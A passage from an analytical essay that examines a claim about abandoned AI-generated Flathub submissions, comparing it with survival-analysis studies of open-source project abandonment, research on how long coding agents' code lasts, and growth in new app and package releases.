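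Even a proven difference would apply only to tagged submissions. People build far more with AI than they send to Flathub, so the abandonment rate among these submissions doesn't determine the overall rate. If, for example, there were 1,200 AI-generated projects, including these 120, and developers had abandoned 40% of the others, the total would be 520 abandoned projects, or 43%. Holwerda's headline would be false, even though every figure in Paterakis's count was correct. If developers had abandoned 80% of the others, the headline would be an understatement, and the count can't distinguish between these cases.

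The claim was also becoming less accurate elsewhere. Reviewers had kept the 120 submissions out of Flathub, but a summary at the top of thingsiplay's Lemmy thread called them "Flathub apps", which suggests that they were in the store and that users were left with dead software.

### Whether the reviewers' time was well spent

Paterakis's count is much better suited to Holwerda's narrower question of why Flathub's volunteers should spend time on these projects when the makers drop most of them within months. For this question, it doesn't matter that the tag partly tracked behaviour, because reviewers can see that behaviour when they decide how much effort to give a submission. They also don't need to know about AI-generated projects that nobody submits. They dealt with nearly four tagged projects for every one still maintained by its developer. If they had accepted all 120, most of those programs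 would probably have been abandoned by their developers.

This is a fairly strong argument for spending less time on such submissions, but it has two weak points.

 

Neither Holwerda nor Sneddon reported how long reviewers spent on each submission. The time could range from a few minutes, if a volunteer spots the signs at once and closes the pull request, to an evening, if they read the code and argue with a chatbot. The ban was meant to make quick refusals normal, and GamingOnLinux quotes a line allowing reviewers to reject such submissions "without any further review".

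The lack of a comparison group also matters here, though less than for Holwerda's headline. If developers drop untagged applications just as often, the tag doesn't help predict which programs will last. Reviewers might still prefer untagged applications, because a person who reads their comments is easier to deal with and may learn something.

Developers were still maintaining 32 of the projects, so a reviewer who assumed that every tagged submission would soon be abandoned would have been wrong about more than a quarter of them. The May ban allowed exceptions for mature, well-maintained projects, and those 32 might have qualified, but Linux Stans noted that Flathub had set no minimum age and described no way to appeal. OpenNET reported that the October rule lets reviewers reject an application if they doubt that anyone will maintain its AI-generated code. To judge this well, reviewers would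 need to know how the 32 differed from the rest when they were first submitted, such as by having an older repository or a developer who answered questions personally. Neither Holwerda nor Sneddon reported any such difference.

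## Are AI-generated projects abandoned sooner than others?

Paterakis's 73% abandonment rate for Flathub came without a comparison group, but researchers were counting abandoned projects long before coding agents existed. Their best-known figures are far lower, but they come from popular projects that had already lasted for years. The figures for new and obscure projects are less precise and considerably higher. Compared with those, 73% still looks high, but not extraordinary.

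### Projects that have not ended yet

A simple percentage can mislead when projects differ in age. Suppose a researcher follows five projects for a year. Developers abandon two of them, one after two months and one after six. Two more stay active all year. The fifth, which began four months before the study ended, is also still active. The abandonment rate is 40%, but this counts the fifth project as a success when it has had little time to fail. Leaving it out would also be wrong, because it did survive for four months.

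Statisticians handle this with survival analysis, which studies the time until an event. *An Empirical Comparison of Developer Retention* (2017) lists recovery from disease, marriage and divorce among the method's uses. A project that is still going when observation stops is "censored", meaning the researcher knows it lasted at least four months but not how much longer it will last.

The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, counts each project only for as long as it was observed. At two months, one of the five projects ends, so four-fifths survive. By six months, the four-month-old project has left the calculation, and two of the remaining three survive. Multiplying 4/5 by 2/3 gives a survival rate of 53%, so the estimated abandonment rate is 47%, not 40%.

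*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) applies the method to 27 real repositories. Twenty-two had gone 180 days without activity. The other five were still active on 21 January 2026, so they were censored on that date. The estimated median time before a project became inactive was 40.6 months.

The 32 Flathub projects that still showed activity are censored too, but without their dates nobody can make the same correction for them.

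### Popular and established projects

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,932 popular GitHub projects. The researchers began with the repositories that had the most stars, GitHub's version of likes, in six programming languages. They defined a project's core developers as the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half its files. In 57% of projects, this was one person. A project counted as abandoned when all its core developers had left. This happened to 315 projects (16%), and new core developers later revived 128 of those (41%).

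Avelino and colleagues counted a core developer as having left if their last commit came at least a year before the newest commit in the repository. Taken literally, this rule misses one-person projects that end in the usual way, when the developer stops and nobody else carries on, because that developer's last commit is also the newest one. The researchers also excluded 338 projects with less than two years of activity. They found only 23 projects, about 1%, whose core developers had left within the first six months, but their sample could not have included a project that ended completely in that time.

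They chose a one-year limit after testing several others on the core developers' histories. With a six-month limit, 41% of these developers would at some point have counted as gone, even though they later came back. A Flathub project that has been quiet for six months may therefore not be abandoned, although a core developer of a famous project has more reason to return than the author of an app that nobody uses.

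In *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (2020), Coelho, Valente and colleagues started from the 10,000 most-starred projects on GitHub and dropped 2,810 whose first and last commits were less than two years apart. They trained a machine-learning model to recognise unmaintained projects by signs such as a dwindling number of commits, so a project with a few sporadic commits could count as unmaintained. Of 2,927 projects that were active in November 2017, 16% had become unmaintained a year later. The match with Avelino and colleagues' figure is a coincidence, because theirs covers each project's whole history rather than a single year.

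Coelho and colleagues also checked the model's classifications with developers, who confirmed about 80% of them. But many of the confirmed projects had not failed. Developers considered 54 of them finished and planned only to fix important bugs, and had deprecated 41, meaning that no more work would follow. If finished projects are this common among the "unmaintained" ones on GitHub, some of the 88 could be finished too.

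A commenter on OSNews' *Most slopcode projects are abandoned and deleted within months of release* cited a study by Coelho and colleagues to argue that AI had changed nothing. The commenter quoted its survival rates after four years, about 38% for Java projects and 79% for Ruby projects, as if they described software projects in general. Coelho and colleagues drew those survival curves only from 2,856 projects that their model had already classed as unmaintained. The curves therefore show how long those projects had lasted, not what share of all projects are abandoned in a given period. They are also flat for the first 24 months, because every project in the sample had at least two years of history, so they contain no information about projects that stop after six months.

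The commenter could have made a better case from the same study. The model classed 2,856 of 5,783 popular projects outside its training data, or 49%, as unmaintained. People were abandoning even software that thousands of users had liked, in large numbers, before AI could write any of it. But the 49% had built up over years, so it can't be compared with what happened at Flathub in a few months.

*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of abandonment closer to the Flathub count's, six months without commits. By that test, developers had abandoned 11,631 of 18,247 scientific projects, or 64%. That share is close to 73%, but the scientific projects lasted far longer, surviving an average of 6.4 years within a 15-year window. A reanalysis on the blog Shape of Code found that developers had abandoned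 only 3% in the first year.

Even the 3% figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the projects. To exclude homework and one-off uploads, Malviya Thakur and colleagues required more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. These criteria excluded any project that someone built alone and dropped after a month. Of about 131 million projects, 430,469 qualified, or roughly one in 300.

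In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) tested different time limits on the same collection. All 18,030 projects with usable histories counted as abandoned with a limit of one month, and 8,010 did with a limit of 36 months. The researchers also found new commits in 2,984 of the 12,570 projects that counted as abandoned by August 2023 under the six-month rule, so nearly a quarter had only been dormant. If the same share of the 88 Flathub projects resumed, about 67 of the 120 (56%) would still be abandoned. The share that resumes is probably lower for the Flathub projects, since nobody can resume work on a repository that its owner has erased without keeping a copy.

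In a sample of 750 projects that appeared to have been revived, 11.5% had shown only automated activity or a single burst of commits. Some of Flathub's 32 survivors may also have shown only this kind of activity.

### From four years to six months

Scaling the figures for established projects down to the age of the Flathub ones requires assuming that Coelho and colleagues' curve applies to all projects, as the commenter did, and that projects die at a constant rate. The curve falls to one half at about 50 months, rounded here to 48, so the share still alive after t months is ½ to the power t/48. After six months this is ½ to the power 1/8, or 91.7%, so about 8% would have died.

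At that rate, 10 of the 120 Flathub projects would have been abandoned within six months. Paterakis counted 88, or 73%. If the rate of abandonment was constant, half of the remaining projects were abandoned about every three months instead of every 48. AI-generated projects would seem to be abandoned about 15 times as fast as others.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison fails because the established projects had already passed the age at which hobby projects are most likely to be abandoned. In a hypothetical group of 100 new handwritten projects, 60 are experiments that their makers drop within six months, and the other 40 follow the slow curve. After six months, all 60 experiments and three of the other projects are gone. After two years, 28 projects are left. A researcher who admits only projects with two years of history will leave out the 63 abandoned in the first six months,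 find that half of the remaining 28 are abandoned over the next four years, and correctly report that half of such projects last another 48 months.

I have to be careful

 which projects I leave out: that would be a sensible motto for anyone who quotes a survival rate. The hundred projects are invented, and the real share of experiments could be much lower than sixty. The way to find out is to follow projects from the day they start.

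### New and little-known projects

Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Survival Rate of GitHub Projects*, studied the survival of all 1,127 repositories created in 2016 in four families of add-on packages, including WordPress plugins and packages for the statistics language R. Many died within their first year. Development typically came in intense bursts separated by long silences. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025), a similar but much larger study, summarizes the 2022 paper as finding that over half of the projects were inactive within four years.

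Hasan and colleagues tracked 403,048 libraries in Maven, a system for distributing reusable code, mostly in Java. They counted a library as abandoned if it had no new release in the last two years of their data, and used its last release as the date of abandonment. For libraries that first appeared between 2015 and 2021, the abandonment rate was 21% to 27% within the first year and 40% to 48% by the end of the second.

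The study's first-year abandonment rate is closer to a six-month rate, because its annual totals add up only if "first year" means the calendar year in which a library appeared. A library that appeared in January was tracked for almost twelve months that year, and one that appeared in December for only a few weeks. The average was about six months if new libraries appeared evenly through the year. The first-year rate is probably the best available base rate for new projects from before the AI boom, and it is about three times the 8% in the worked example.

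It is also likely to be too low for hobby software, because Hasan and colleagues excluded every library with only one release. That leaves out the projects Paterakis described, which somebody publishes once and never touches again. If a quarter of all new libraries were like this, a first-year abandonment rate of 25% among the others would become 44% overall.

An older study, *Collaboration on Social Media* (Yoshikawa, Iwata and Sawada, 2014), covers the most obscure projects. It analysed 317,077 GitHub projects with more than 30 commits, using records from February 2011 to May 2013. More than half had no stars. Since the researchers could not know when a project had ended, they measured how long it took to reach 90% of its commits. About 20% of projects reached that point within a month and about 40% within three months, while about 20% took more than 20 months.

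Yoshikawa and colleagues also sorted 200 randomly chosen projects by hand. They found that 45% had stalled within a few months of starting, another 45% had several busy periods separated by months with no commits, and only 10% received steady updates. Anyone who checked on a single day would have mistaken many of the intermittently active projects for abandoned ones.

The study's records stop in May 2013, so a project that began that April could show only about a month of commits, however long it lasted. This is the censoring problem again, and it makes projects' lifespans look too short. The minimum of 30 commits has the opposite effect, because it excludes projects that were abandoned within a few hours.

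Censoring can make project lifespans look even shorter. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (2019) reports an average of 2.6 months between the first and last recorded actions on a GitHub repository. The average repository in the data was only 3.5 months old, so the short span does not by itself indicate mass abandonment.

The choice of projects can matter even more. *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (2019) reports a median lifespan of five years for repositories cited in computer-science papers. For computational-science repositories, which were identified by their own references to publications, the median was 15 days. One repository had received all its commits on a single day in September 2014, before chatbots could write software. Some scientists had put a copy of their code online and did any further work on it in private. The OSnews reader with the private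 code server does much the same with AI-generated tools.

None of these samples consists of small Linux desktop applications. In a post about keeping Flathub's applications maintained, Siosm gives no abandonment rate but recommends flatpak-tracker to people who want to help. The project checks a collection of Flatpak applications for outdated runtimes and broken donation links, then reports the problems it finds. Its records might show how many ordinary applications use outdated runtimes, but this would be only a rough guide to abandonment, since a developer can keep fixing an application's bugs without updating its runtime.

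A reasonable guess, based on the Maven and GitHub figures, is that developers abandon between a quarter and a half of small, new, hand-written projects within about six months. The Flathub rate would then be one and a half to three times as high, rather than the nine times calculated from established projects. Part of that gap could come from how reviewers chose which submissions to tag, or from developers becoming discouraged after Flathub refused their submissions. AI probably still makes some difference, because people now need to put so little work into a project before publishing it, but the size of the difference is unknown.

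### Following AI-generated projects

Predictions that AI-generated projects will be abandoned early are easier to find than studies that track them. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, predicted that a lot of the code now arriving on GitHub will be abandoned. It cited a 2026 report by the security company Black Duck, which examined 947 commercial codebases and found that 93% contained components with no development in the last two years.

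The 93% figure is weak evidence about AI, because most components that nobody had touched for two years date from before coding agents were in wide use. The figure can also be high even if developers are maintaining nearly all components. If a codebase contains 100 components, and each has a 3% chance of being dormant, the chance that at least one is dormant is 95%.

*GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset about repositories that run coding agents automatically, follows projects over time. A repository can contain workflows, which are instructions that GitHub carries out when, for example, somebody proposes a change. Some workflows call a coding agent to review the change or write a fix. According to Kaplan-Meier estimates, 10% of repositories dropped all their agent workflows within a month of adopting them, 20% within three months and 44% within a year.

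A project can stop using an agent and carry on, so the 44% is not an abandonment rate. On 13 September 2026, 32 repositories of R packages, including some from the tidyverse, a popular set of tools for data analysis, all stopped using agents. That looks like a joint decision by maintainers rather than 32 separate abandonments. The dataset also covers projects that adopted an agent for certain tasks, regardless of who wrote their code.

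### How many purely human projects are left

A study of AI-generated projects would need to compare them with projects that aren't AI-generated, and new projects of that kind are becoming scarce. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 12,794 GitHub projects started after 29 August 2025. The traces included agent configuration files, commits crediting an agent as an author, and pull requests from known agents. By early April 2026, 72% of the projects had at least one trace, or 76% by an estimate that allows for some hidden use. Among 127,670 older projects, the corresponding figures were 26% and 33%.

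A project can use an agent without letting it write most of the code. Among the new projects with traces of agent use, 23% had no commits that the researchers could attribute to AI. In 41%, AI had assisted with more than a fifth of the commits. A fifth is well short of "mostly", so the 72% can't be read as the share of new projects that are AI-generated. Robbes and colleagues did find many new projects with AI assistance in more than 80% of commits, which had been very rare among older projects.

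The sample also leaves out the smallest projects, because it includes only those with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars. Many of the small applications that Flathub rejected would probably have missed at least one of these thresholds. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may favour projects that use agents, because agents can produce commits quickly. A beginner writing a first program by hand might take at least a year to reach 100 commits.

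Between 3,000 and 3,600 of the new projects may have been written by people, but some of those are doubtful. The median commit that appeared to be human added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues thought it implausible that people had suddenly begun to write so much more, and suspected that agents had written many of these commits without leaving a trace. For instance, a developer can easily turn off the line that credits Claude Code.

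Hidden AI use would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose developers abandon 70% of AI-generated projects and 50% of hand-written ones, but 30% of the projects counted as hand-written are really AI-generated. The measured abandonment rate for that group would be 56%, and the gap would appear to be 14 points instead of 20.

Human work is much easier to find in old packages. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. Developers declared AI involvement in 2.93% of commits over the year to 29 July 2026, although the monthly rate rose from 0.48% to 5.32%. But these projects have already survived their early months, when the risk of abandonment is high, so they don't represent new ones.

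A researcher could instead check how many of the applications submitted to Flathub in, say, 2021 were still active six months later. Almost none of them would contain AI-written code. But other things have changed since then, including Flathub's rules and the number of people submitting, so any difference might not be entirely due to AI.

### A comparison that would settle it

In a 2025 study, Malviya Thakur and colleagues tested whether scientific software projects are abandoned sooner than others. They matched scientific projects with similar non-scientific ones and applied the same filters and test of abandonment to both groups. The scientific projects lasted longer, contrary to what many people expected. A study of AI-generated projects could use much the same method, but without the filters that remove projects abandoned early.

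A study comparing how soon AI-generated and other projects are abandoned would have to begin with a list compiled when the projects first appear. If a researcher waits a year and then searches GitHub, deleted projects will be missing, and the main difference between the two groups may be how often they are deleted. Yoshikawa and colleagues used an archive of public GitHub events, which keeps a record of a project's early activity even if its owner later removes it.

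The next step is to match the projects on whatever else affects their survival. In *Social Popularity of GitHub Projects*, Kaushik and Chahal (2026) analysed more than 73,000 repositories and identified human capital, the people available to do the work, as the most important factor. They found that heavy public attention could be a liability, particularly for projects with too few contributors to deal with it. If AI-generated projects usually have one developer, the weaknesses of working alone would look like effects of AI in an unmatched comparison. Subject matters too, since many of the new projects in Robbes and colleagues' sample are themselves tools for coding agents, a field in which a new idea may become a standard feature within a month.

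Matching AI-generated projects with handwritten ones by amount of code would be a mistake. Five thousand lines take weeks or months to write by hand, but an agent can produce them in an afternoon. The comparison would then be between a committed developer and someone who might have just been trying out a new tool. Matching by hours of work would be fairer, but repositories don't record them.

Comparing projects by the same developer would avoid much of this problem. Many programmers now have some repositories that they wrote by hand and others that an agent mostly wrote. If they abandon the agent-written ones sooner, the explanation can't be that AI attracts less persistent people. *Will It Survive?* (2026), which studies how long individual lines of code last, takes a similar precaution. It compares agents' code only with human code in the same repository, because pooling all repositories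 would partly compare busy projects with quiet ones. However, comparing projects by the same developer leaves out people who can't program without AI, and they may account for many of the 88.

As with the Flathub count, researchers would have to account for people who make very many projects. One developer in *Agentic Very Much!* had 110 new repositories with traces of agent use, more than Microsoft had. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) handles a similar problem with lines of code by resampling whole repositories to estimate uncertainty. A study of projects could resample whole developers.

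If the true rates were 73% and 60%, a study would need about 200 independent projects in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The main difficulty would be finding 200 new applications that people had certainly written by hand.

Finally, somebody should ask the developers of the 88 projects why they stopped and whether they still use their program every day. In *Beyond the Grave*, student researchers read commit messages, bug reports and documentation for 750 projects but could not establish why work had paused in 52.5% of them. Coelho and colleagues sent 302 emails and learned from the 112 replies that many quiet projects were finished.

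## How long code written by AI agents lasts

A project can be abandoned even though its code is sound, for instance because its only developer changed jobs. Code can also disappear from a thriving project as developers replace old parts with better ones. Holwerda conflated the two when he partly blamed the abandonment of Flathub applications on barely working code that nobody could follow. Maintained projects make it easier to study whether AI-written code is bad enough to need replacing, because somebody is there to replace it.

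### The disposable-code hypothesis

According to the "disposable code" hypothesis, projects quickly merge agents' code into the main version, but developers soon rewrite or delete it. If that is right, agents mostly postpone work, because the time a team saves writing code goes into redoing it.

The best-known evidence comes from GitClear (2024), a company that sells tools for analysing programmers' work. It examined 153 million changed lines of code written between January 2020 and December 2023. It measured "churn", the percentage of lines reverted or updated less than two weeks after they first appear, and projected that churn in 2024 would be double that of 2021, its pre-AI baseline. The study compared years, not AI-written and human-written lines, so other changes in the industry after 2021 could have contributed to the projected increase.

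Two years later, the company could identify AI users by combining usage records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code with 2,172 weeks of individual programmers' work (Harding 2026, *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*). In an average week, people who didn't use AI churned 9 lines and regular users churned 87, more than nine times as many. Regular users also produced about 4.2 times as much, so their churn was roughly 2.2 times as high relative to their output.

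Harding, GitClear's chief executive, doesn't credit AI with the whole difference in output. The heaviest users were probably more often senior programmers, people at startups, or people having an unusually productive week. Regular users' output was only about 25% higher than their own a year earlier. The same differences between people could explain much of the extra churn. Harding also warns that churn doesn't always mean the code was bad, since a programmer may rewrite last week's work because a manager changed the plan.

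By the middle of 2026, churn was no longer the company's main worry. Harding told LeadDev that it had risen "only somewhat". LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes a study of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, in which duplicated code had risen by 81%. Duplication makes maintenance harder because a developer who finds a mistake in one copy has to find and correct the others.

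### Following 648,959 lines

*Will It Survive?* is a more direct test. Three researchers at Concordia University in Montreal released it in January 2026 and revised it in November. They used AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests that records which agent, if any, made each one. They chose 215 repositories with at least two contributors and published releases, among other requirements. These projects had merged 2,794 of the pull requests, which added 648,959 lines of code.

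People made 1,327 of the pull requests, and Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks, made 412. The remaining 1,055 came from Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which the researchers call supervised assistants because a developer directs them and checks the result. These labels are imperfect. In a sample of the agents' pull requests that the researchers audited, the agent had done a substantial part of the coding in 87%. Leaving out those that turned out to be human work barely changed the results.

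The researchers followed each line from the day a project merged it until a later commit changed or deleted it. They stopped tracking on 31 December 2025, at least five months after the last merge. Lines still intact then count as censored, as do projects still active when a study of abandonment ends.

They compared agents' lines with human lines in the same repository, using a hazard ratio. If developers change 10 of every 1,000 still-intact human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that they change 8 of every 1,000 still-intact agent lines that day. A ratio above 1 would support the disposable-code hypothesis.

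When every pull request had equal weight, the ratio was 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.93. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of the lines written by agents and 34.5% of those written by humans. The ratio was 0.76 for the supervised assistants and 0.95 for Devin, which is too close to 1 to show a difference between Devin's code and human code.

Disposable code should be most visible in the first two weeks, the period GitClear uses to measure churn. In that time developers changed 8.3% of the supervised assistants' lines, 9.6% of human lines and 12.0% of Devin's. The ratio for all agents together was 1.01 in this period and fell to 0.65 after 90 days. Of these results, Devin's comes closest to supporting the hypothesis, although 88% of its lines were unchanged after two weeks.

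These results don't establish that agents write more durable code than people. Projects had typically merged the supervised assistants' work in June 2025 rather than April, so its later months fell in a different part of the year. When the researchers compared only code that the same repository had merged in the same month, the supervised assistants' ratio rose to 0.96. That estimate is imprecise because few repositories had merged both kinds of code in the same month, but timing may explain much of the advantage. Without equal weighting, the ratio for all agents was 0.91, and chance could easily explain the difference from 1.

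### How the method changes the answer

Other researchers had variously found that agents' code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. In November 2026 the Concordia researchers tried to find out why these findings differed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* starts with the same pull requests and varies nine decisions that researchers have to make in such a study. Seven affect how long the code seems to last, and the other two affect the explanation of who changed it and why.

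The table gives some of the resulting hazard ratios. In the first row, every line counts once, and the comparison is with human lines from all the repositories. Each of the other rows changes that method in one way.

| Change to the method | Supervised assistants | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Every pull request counts once | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Every block of consecutive lines counts once | 0.83 | 1.56 |
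| At most 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Third-party and machine-generated files included | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Only changes to the code's structure count | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Comparison only within the same repository | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Only pull requests with eight months of follow-up | too few | 1.70 |

The supervised assistants stay below 1 throughout, while Devin's code can look either far more or far less durable than human code.

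Whether a study counts lines or contributions can reverse its result, as an invented example shows. In March, an agent makes ten contributions to an online shop. One adds 1,000 lines of country names and postal rates, and the other nine each add 10 lines to the payment system. Human programmers also make ten contributions, of 100 lines each. By September, the shop's developers have corrected 50 of the agent's postal lines and rewritten half of each of its payment contributions, and 30 lines of each human contribution have changed. Counted by line, about 9% of the agent's code has changed, compared with 30% of the human code. Averaged across contributions, the share changed is 45.5% for the agent and 30% for the humans.

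Developers have changed 95 of the agent's 1,090 lines, or 9%, compared with 30% of the human lines, so the agent's code looks very durable if every line counts equally. If every contribution counts equally instead, the average share changed is 45.5% for the agent and still 30% for the humans, which makes the agent's code look disposable.

Devin's ratio also depends heavily on a single pull request, which added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Those lines were 42% of all Devin's lines in the study, and developers changed only 4.8% of them. Without that pull request, the ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42. Counting every line equally and giving each pull request equal weight are both valid, but the second is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know what will happen to Devin's next pull request. Sampling a limited number of lines from each pull request has much the same effect, because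 it reduces the influence of very large ones.

Requiring eight months of follow-up nearly doubled Devin's ratio, mainly because it excluded 142 of Devin's more recent pull requests, including the one to pdfme. When the researchers excluded the same 142 but followed the others for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, compared with 1.70 at eight months. The increase therefore doesn't suggest that Devin's code gets worse with age.

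The comparison between agents and people depends on which files are counted. Many repositories contain copies of other people's code, or files that a program generates and later replaces all at once. People had submitted 96% of such lines in the sample, most of them in a single file. Including them raised the share of human-submitted lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5%. This made the agents' code look more than twice as durable as people's code, mainly because of routine file replacement.

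The simplest way to track a line of code is by its line number. But if somebody adds a one-line comment at the top of a file, line 40 becomes line 41, and this method may report a change that never happened. The researchers checked 300 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the changes it reports are real, compared with 99% for a method that recognises a line after it moves. On a sample of the code, switching from the more accurate method to line numbers lowered Devin's ratio from 1.29 to 0.99, because the false changes affected human code more.

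Among edits to a line's content, 19% changed only spacing. In the lingo.dev project, one commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin to pass an automatic style check, and only 17 of those edits changed the code's structure. Ignoring cosmetic edits never reversed a result, but it strengthened the supervised assistants' advantage within the same repository, as the figure fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

Looking only at code within the same repository avoids comparing busy projects with quiet ones, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code. The researchers found no difference in how often developers changed the two, but this rules out very little. With so few repositories, they could reliably have detected a difference only if developers changed Devin's lines at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

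Single projects are even less informative. In one repository, developers changed 17% of the lines written by supervised assistants and 93% of those written by humans. In another, they changed 73% of the assistants' lines and 1% of the human ones.

One commit can delete a whole folder, so lines from the same project tend to survive or disappear together. Treating all 644,177 lines in the main analysis as independent therefore understates the uncertainty, giving Devin's ratio of 0.90 a range of 0.88–0.91. Accounting for the link between lines in the same repository widens the range to 0.43–1.89.

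This decision changes the result for Devin more than any other. Developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code from all repositories in 15 of the 22 analyses that compare them when lines are treated as independent, but in only 3 when they aren't. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels identifying code as Devin's or human, they got about as many such results by chance.

The researchers ran 88 analyses, 44 for supervised assistants and 44 for Devin, and allowed for shared fate in all of them. The supervised assistants' code lasted longer than human code in 24 analyses, about as long in 19 and not as long in one. These results are more favourable to the assistants than shuffled labels would produce. This was mainly due to Copilot, the only agent whose code clearly outlasted human code within the same repository. For Devin, 40 of the 44 analyses showed no difference from human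 code.

### Why developers change the code

An agent's survival rate doesn't show whether developers were repairing its code or extending it. A separate group, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, looked at this in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (May 2026). They compared 508 files that agents had created with 508 that people had created, in 100 repositories with more than 100 stars each. They took up to ten files of each kind from each repository, all from the same period, and collected every later commit up to 31 January 2026.

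The agents' files received 1,543 later commits, or 3.0 per file, and the humans' files received 1,695, or 3.3 per file. The gap was widest in the first month, when the agents' files had about half as many commits as the humans' files, and it narrowed from the fourth month. Changes to the agents' files tended to affect a smaller part of the file than changes to the humans' files.

Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to human files. There was about one fix for every three agent files and more than one for every two human files. New features were the most common reason for changing an agent's file, accounting for 21.8% of commits, compared with 15.1% for human files. Sawada and colleagues suggest that agents' code often works but doesn't cover everything the project needs. Another possible reason is that developers ask agents for new features more often,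 and new features tend to grow. In the Concordia sample, 47% of Devin's pull requests added features, compared with 40% of those by people.

The difference in the number of commits is small and may depend on which agents are in the sample. When the Concordia researchers applied a similar method to their own data, human files received 0.140 commits a month, the supervised assistants' files 0.102 and Devin's 0.156.

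The figures for bug fixes are even less reliable, because they depend on classifying the purpose of each commit. Software usually does this by looking for keywords in the commit message, which can badly misclassify commits. An early version of the rules in *Will It Survive?* treated "auth", as in "authentication", as a sign of security work. It also matched "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to sign their commits, so agents' code appeared to need a great deal of security work. The keyword rules also counted the commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines as a bug fix, because its message begins with "fix".

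*Revisiting* used three AI models to classify the 5,303 commits that had changed the code. The models agreed with human judgements about as well as two people agreed with each other, and much better than the keyword rules did. After correcting for the models' mistakes, the study found that about a quarter of the commits were bug fixes, whether the code they changed came from people, supervised assistants or Devin.

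Some researchers have found a difference. According to *Will It Survive?*, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests were followed by a bug-fixing pull request within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Xia and Miller also found more repairs to agents' code. The Concordia researchers applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data and counted fewer repairs to agents' code than to human code with the keyword rules, but more with the AI models. Chance could explain either result. Agents' code may need somewhat more fixing than human code, but these studies disagree.

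In both studies, people made most of the later changes. They made 83% of the later commits to agents' files in Sawada and colleagues' study and 88% of the commits that changed agents' code in the Concordia study. When an agent did return, it was usually to its own code. Devin typically returned after 2.8 days and Copilot after 42. The researchers compared 20 of Devin's returns with its original pull requests and found that in 14 it was continuing the same work or doing the next in a series of similar tasks. Some of the early changes to Devin's code are therefore continuations of earlier work rather than repairs.

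### Is AI-written code unmaintainable?

The developers of these projects mostly did not replace agents' code quickly or keep repairing it. They would have had to do one or the other if such code were generally unmaintainable, so this is good evidence against the strong claim that code is disposable simply because an agent wrote it.

The code's survival is weaker evidence that it is easy to maintain. Developers may leave a line alone because it works, because nothing uses it, or because they don't understand it and are afraid to touch it. Sawada and colleagues mention the last two possibilities. Lines also survive longer when nobody maintains them, and there is some reason to worry about such neglect. The GitClear study that LeadDev describes also found that developers' reworking of code more than a year old had fallen by 74% since 2023.

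A better test would be to time developers making the same change to AI-written and human-written code, then check whether the change works. Harding suggests future research into whether AI users' code takes longer to change. Five or six months is also a short time in the life of a program. All the agents' code in the Concordia and Sawada studies dates from before August 2025, and newer agents may do better or worse.

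The results also apply only to code that somebody had accepted. Projects reject agents' pull requests more often than people's, as the Concordia researchers acknowledge, so the worst of the agents' work never entered their sample. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, of which 40 are bad, and reviewers catch 36 of the bad ones. A study of the merged code would find only 4 bad changes out of 64, about 6%. A person who accepts all of the same agent's changes without reading them gets all 40 bad ones and then asks the agent to build on top of them.

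Most of the applications in Paterakis's count had probably never been through anything like this. Their makers were often the only people involved, and Flathub's reviewers complained that they were reading code the submitters had not read. The methods in these studies also wouldn't work on such projects, because if a developer abandons an application the day after publishing it, every line survives unchanged and the code appears more durable than Linux's.

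People who never read their code also depend on the agent to maintain it, which is the work agents did least in these projects. People made nearly nine in ten of the later commits, so the agents' code survived partly because humans maintained it. There is much less evidence about what happens when an agent maintains its own code for months with nobody checking it.

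## Have AI tools produced more software worth using?

Holwerda asked in July where all the amazing new software was. People are publishing far more programs than they were two years ago, which partly answers his question, but use in the big app stores has not risen to match. Some of the most valuable results are hard for outsiders to see because they are repairs to existing software or tools used only inside a company.

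### The number of new programs

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Apple's App Store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025, 30% more than the year before, and almost 560,000 in the first half of 2026. The New York Times published these estimates, and Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, and TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* repeated them. At this rate the store will gain more than a million apps in 2026. The previous record was 890,000, set in 2016, so developers were releasing apps in large numbers long before they had coding agents.

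*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found a similar acceleration in packages, the reusable components programmers use to build larger programs. On crates.io, which distributes packages for the language Rust, the number of new packages grew by 19% a year between the release of ChatGPT and the release of Claude Code in February 2025, and by 123% a year after that. On PyPI, the equivalent for Python, growth rose from 1% to 23% a year, still slightly below the 26% rate before ChatGPT.

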